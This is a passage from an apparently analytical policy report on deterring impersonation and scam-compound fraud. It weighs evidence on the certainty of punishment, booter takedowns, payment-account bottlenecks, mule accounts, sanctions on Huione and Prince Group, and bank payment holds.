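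Fixed costs fall hardest on small firms. Meta was quoted at least $20 to verify one advertiser, which is trivial for a company spending $10,000 but at least 40% of a $50 campaign. The EU limits its checks on financial advertisers to the largest platforms and search engines, which spares smaller services but gives scammers a reason to use them. UK Finance also wants the strictest duties for the largest platforms, but warns that proportionality "must not become a loophole". A smaller platform could have less paperwork but still have to pay if it ignored a report of fraud.

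## Can offenders be deterred directly, or their money cut off?

Regulators can make banks and platforms pay because those firms have assets and licences to lose. Many impersonation fraudsters have neither, or live where American and European courts can't reach them. Governments can still try to punish them, shut down the services they use or stop them from keeping the money. Research on other online crimes suggests that cutting off payments is the most promising of these, but the accounts in those studies were harder to replace than the ones impersonation fraudsters use.

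### Certain punishment and severe punishment

In the simple version of Becker's formula, the chance of punishment and its size matter equally, but real offenders seem to respond more to the chance of getting caught. The criminologist Daniel Nagin draws this conclusion in *Deterrence*, partly from five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing.

Three of the five studies found no deterrent effect from tougher sentences. In Florida, for instance, offending barely fell when people turned 18 and faced adult courts. California's "three strikes" law had a moderate effect. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among people with two serious convictions, who risked 25 years or more for a third, than among similar people with one. But the cost of imprisoning people for that long probably far exceeded the benefit. The clearest success was an experiment with people who owed court fines. Many more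 paid when the alternative was a short but almost certain jail term.

Nagin suggests that certainty matters more than severity partly because people can lose friends and standing when they are arrested, whatever the sentence. A scammer who works abroad under a false name risks neither until police identify him. These studies concern ordinary crime, and a professional fraudster may weigh the odds more carefully than a teenager who steals cars. Long sentences might therefore deter him more, but only if he had a realistic chance of receiving one.

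Nagin also points out that the certainty of punishment is the product of several probabilities. Gallup's survey suggests that Americans report about 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Suppose that police identify a suspect in one in 20 of the reported cases, that half of the suspects are in countries willing to arrest them, and that courts convict half of those. The chance that a scam leads to a conviction is then

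0.13 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0016,

or about one in 600. Only the 13% is a measurement. The estimate for romance-baiting scams mentioned earlier is lower still, with the authorities catching fewer than 0.05% of the people behind them. At that rate, a ten-year sentence amounts to an average of less than two days in prison per offender. To match a 5% chance of one year in prison, the sentence would have to be 100 years.

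When the FBI broke up a money-laundering network in New York in 2022, it identified 259 Americans who had lost $18 million to one group of Cambodian scam compounds, according to the U.S. Treasury's *U.S. and U.K. Take Largest Action Ever* (2025). The U.S. government estimates that Americans lost at least $10 billion to scams based in Southeast Asia in 2024 alone, over 500 times as much.

### Offenders whom penalties barely reach

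The best-known American penalties for AI-voice impersonation followed the fake Biden robocalls of January 2024, which discouraged New Hampshire voters from voting in a primary. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. Lingo Telecom, which had vouched for the false caller ID, agreed to pay $1 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in 2025.

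The calls didn't take anyone's money, and the FCC was dealing with an American consultant and an American telephone company. A large fine is much less of a deterrent to an offender who can't pay it. If someone with $50,000 has a 1% chance of a $6 million fine, the expected penalty is $500, not $60,000, because nobody can collect the rest. In February 2024, the FCC also ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law on robocalls. The ruling gives the authorities another offence to charge, but a scammer who clones a grandson's voice is already committing fraud, and the ruling does little to raise his chance of getting caught.

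Penalties on individuals are even less useful when the caller has no choice. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans* (2026) describes how scam compounds recruit people with fake offers of customer service jobs, take their passports, and use debt and violence to make them defraud strangers. Some former workers reported daily quotas of people to target. A worker who refuses can expect swift punishment from the managers, which is more certain than the remote threat of foreign prosecution. Prosecuting the workers would often punish trafficking victims, and the managers could replace them.

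### How long do takedowns last?

Some of the best measurements of how police action affects online crime concern booters, websites that knock other sites or home internet connections offline for a subscription that typically costs $10 to $20 a month. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used decoy servers that looked like machines booters could exploit to count attacks. It modelled the trend and seasonal pattern from June 2016 to April 2019 and found that five of the periods when attacks fell well below the model closely followed police action or related events. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied two later waves of website seizures.

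The last column of the table spreads each fall over a year, assuming that the number of attacks would otherwise have been steady.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Share of a year's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 7.5% |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 1.4% |
| Takedown of the Webstresser booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 1.2% |
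| Sentencing over Mirai attack software and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 6.2% |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 6.2% |
| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most | 2.3–4.6% |
| Police seize 13 more, May 2023 | Minimal | | |

Collier and colleagues began with the falls in attacks and then looked for explanations, so they may have credited police with some falls that were coincidental. They found no consistent effect from well-publicised court cases, which is a reason to be wary of the 40% figure. Differences between countries make the other results more convincing. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell significantly in the United States and Germany but not in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%, probably in retaliation against the Dutch police, who had led the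 operation.

The longest-lasting effect followed a phone call between an FBI agent and the owner of HackForums, who then closed the section where booters advertised. Removing a single booter can send its customers to a competitor. After the FBI's action in December 2018, one surviving booter ended up with about 60% of the market.

Seized booters also came back quickly. Vu and colleagues found that more than half of the sites seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day, and every site seized in the second wave returned, typically within two. But the new addresses attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones. Losing visitors hurts a booter, which needs customers to find it, but would do less harm to scammers, who contact victims themselves and can send the next one a different link.

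Britain's National Crime Agency tried warning booters' customers instead. For about six months from December 2017, it bought Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. British attacks stopped growing while American ones continued to rise. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, but according to Vu and colleagues the effect disappeared soon after they ended. Many booter customers are teenagers who, unlike professional scammers, don't realise they are breaking the law. Some of scammers' money mules may not realise it either, so similar adverts might work better on them.

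### Three banks behind most spam

Booters were also vulnerable to losing their means of payment. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research cited by Collier and colleagues. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

Sellers who advertised by spam had an even narrower bottleneck. Around 2010, researchers followed links in spam for medicines, replica watches and pirated software, and bought goods from the sites. They used card records for 76 of the purchases to identify the banks that had received the money. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam.

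The sellers could easily replace almost everything except their merchant accounts, which let them take card payments. A new web address cost as little as a dollar, and thousands of companies could host the site. But a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks knowingly accepted such risky customers. Banks also held back some of the takings, which a seller could lose if the bank closed the account.

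Let M be the number of days an account lasts and T the number of days needed to replace it. A seller with one account at a time can take payments for a share

M/(M + T)

of the time. If accounts last 30 days and take 15 to replace, the seller is in business 67% of the time. Closing accounts twice as fast cuts this to 50%, so takings fall by a quarter. If a replacement takes only one day, the same effort reduces takings by about 3%. A scarce input is therefore a good target only if it is also slow to replace. Sellers can protect themselves by keeping spare accounts, as one online pharmacy did at four banks, but spares cost money.

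A follow-up study tested what happened when brand owners complained to the card networks about particular accounts. Over about two years, researchers placed 429 successful orders with 40 networks of pharmacy and software sellers. All but a handful of the accounts named in complaints disappeared within 30 days. The table shows where the next payment to the seller went after an account fell out of use.

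| Next payment | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers to change banks, but the researchers were nearly as likely to find a seller still taking payments after a complaint as without one. Among software sellers, successful purchases ended after 38% of the accounts named in complaints, compared with 18% of the others, but the 38% represents only six of 16 accounts. One software company had gone after every new account its counterfeiters opened, and a Russian-language forum participant wrote that "the sun is setting" on the trade. For pharmacies, the figure was slightly lower with a complaint than without one.

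Some sellers evaded complaints by dropping the complaining company's products, and many pharmacies began disguising the nature of their sales from the card networks. Others tried to identify undercover buyers and lost genuine customers as a result. After one pharmacy network demanded photo ID, a marketer working for it said only about 10% of his orders were going through.

### Are mule accounts as scarce?

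The spammers needed accounts that could take card payments, and Visa and Mastercard could fine the banks that provided them. A fraudster who wants a bank transfer from a victim can use almost any ordinary account. UK Finance counted more than 12,000 disrupted mules in 2025, which suggests a large supply. For mule accounts, T may be close to zero, particularly for an organisation that collects spare accounts.

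The money also soon moves beyond the first account. Frontier Economics calls an account that receives money from another mule account a "second-generation mule". Britain's refund rule charges the firm that received the victim's payment, so a bank whose mule accounts come later in the chain has less reason to look for them.

Cryptocurrency wallets are even easier to replace, because anyone can create one in seconds for free. There are fewer exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and fewer marketplaces where scammers hire money launderers. These marketplaces hold payments until both sides have done what they promised, so users have to trust them, and a new one needs time to earn that trust. The marketplaces are therefore better targets than wallets, unless a trusted competitor is already open.

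### Huione and the marketplace that replaced it

In October 2025, the United States cut the Cambodian financial group Huione off from the U.S. banking system. The U.S. Treasury said Huione had laundered at least $4 billion since August 2021. It traced $336 million of this to online scams, including investment scams, and $37 million to North Korean thefts, but didn't break down the remaining 90% or so.

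After the US action against Huione, criminals moved to Xinbi Guarantee, a Chinese-language marketplace with many of the same customers, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* (2026). Xinbi started around 2022 and has processed more than $24 billion. Around June 2025, as police attention grew, it began moving merchants onto a private messaging app and introduced its own payment app. The United States has now sanctioned Xinbi and seized some of its infrastructure and wallets. In June 2026, it also proposed extending the Huione ban to the company H-Pay and any successor, to stop Huione from evading it.

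This is clear evidence of displacement, but moving may still have been costly. If launderers had to charge 30% instead of 20%, for example, a scammer would keep 70 cents of each stolen dollar instead of 80, and earn an eighth less before other costs. The Treasury hasn't published launderers' fees from before and after the measures.

### Prince Group after its leader's arrest

The US government also targeted the owners of scam compounds, who can have far more for a court to seize than the workers do. On the day it finalised the Huione ban, it sanctioned 146 people and companies linked to Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, and charged its chairman, Chen Zhi, with fraud and money laundering conspiracies. Prince Group denied the accusations. The case involved the forfeiture of about $15 billion in Bitcoin, the largest in the Justice Department's history, according to the law firm Willkie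 (2025). That is more than the estimated $10 billion that Americans lost to Southeast Asian scams in 2024.

Cambodia later arrested Chen and extradited him to China. Prince Group largely closed down, and workers fled its compounds, as Greig (2026) reported in *US issues more sanctions against Prince Group scam center affiliates*. Pursuing the remaining money has been harder. The first sanctions named Hu Xiaowei, reportedly the group's second-in-command, under only one of his four identities, according to OCCRP's *US Slaps New Round of Sanctions on Cambodia’s Prince Group*. A second round in June 2026 covered all four identities and several of his companies. In November, the United States added four people and 41 companies, and said that Prince Group executives had moved assets to relatives, assistants and shell companies.

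At least one operation seems to have moved abroad. American prosecutors allege that Chui Kok Wa left Cambodia after the disruption there, started a scam compound in Madagascar, and used it to steal $516,695 from 74 victims' cryptocurrency wallets. Police disrupted that compound within months. Greig also reports that China has executed several compound leaders over the past two years, so anyone who opens a new compound faces some risk of very severe punishment.

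The sums seized and the emptied compounds are evidence that the campaign hurt Prince Group, but they don't measure the number of victims. Neither the sanctions announcements nor the press reports compare fraud losses before and after the arrests. The closures could have reduced American losses, or other groups could have taken on the displaced workers and kept losses the same.

### Holding and recovering the money

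A bank has little time to freeze a payment once it arrives. In the Brazilian case mentioned earlier, the median delay before money left was three minutes. If money kept leaving at that rate, only about 3% of payments would still be in the account after 15 minutes. British receiving firms returned 16% of claim value under the refund rule. Losing that share of takings wouldn't deter an offender whose attempts cost five cents each. In the earlier example, a detector would still have to block 98.5% of attempts to remove the profit, instead of 98.75%.

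Holding a payment gives everyone more time to detect fraud, as delaying commission did for merchants who paid affiliates. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 large first payments to new recipients for a day, and ten of them, averaging £10,000, are fraudulent. If three of the ten victims discover the deception that day, the hold saves £30,000, which makes it worthwhile if the delay costs the other 990 customers less than about £30 each on average. Delaying a used car purchase may cost the buyer little, but delaying a house purchase could cost far more, so customers would need a way to arrange urgent payments in advance.

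Holding a payment for a day can work even if the bank doesn't recognise that a voice was cloned. A fake family emergency call depends on urgency, and during the delay the victim may hear from the relative being impersonated. The offender can respond by asking for several smaller payments or for cryptocurrency, so the hold has to cover those too.

A day's hold helps much less when someone has been paying into a fake investment platform for months and still believes in it. Recovering that money depends on tracing it through several accounts or wallets. The Bitcoin seizure in the Prince Group case shows that governments can sometimes seize such money on a huge scale, but only after an investigation far too expensive to repeat for every victim.
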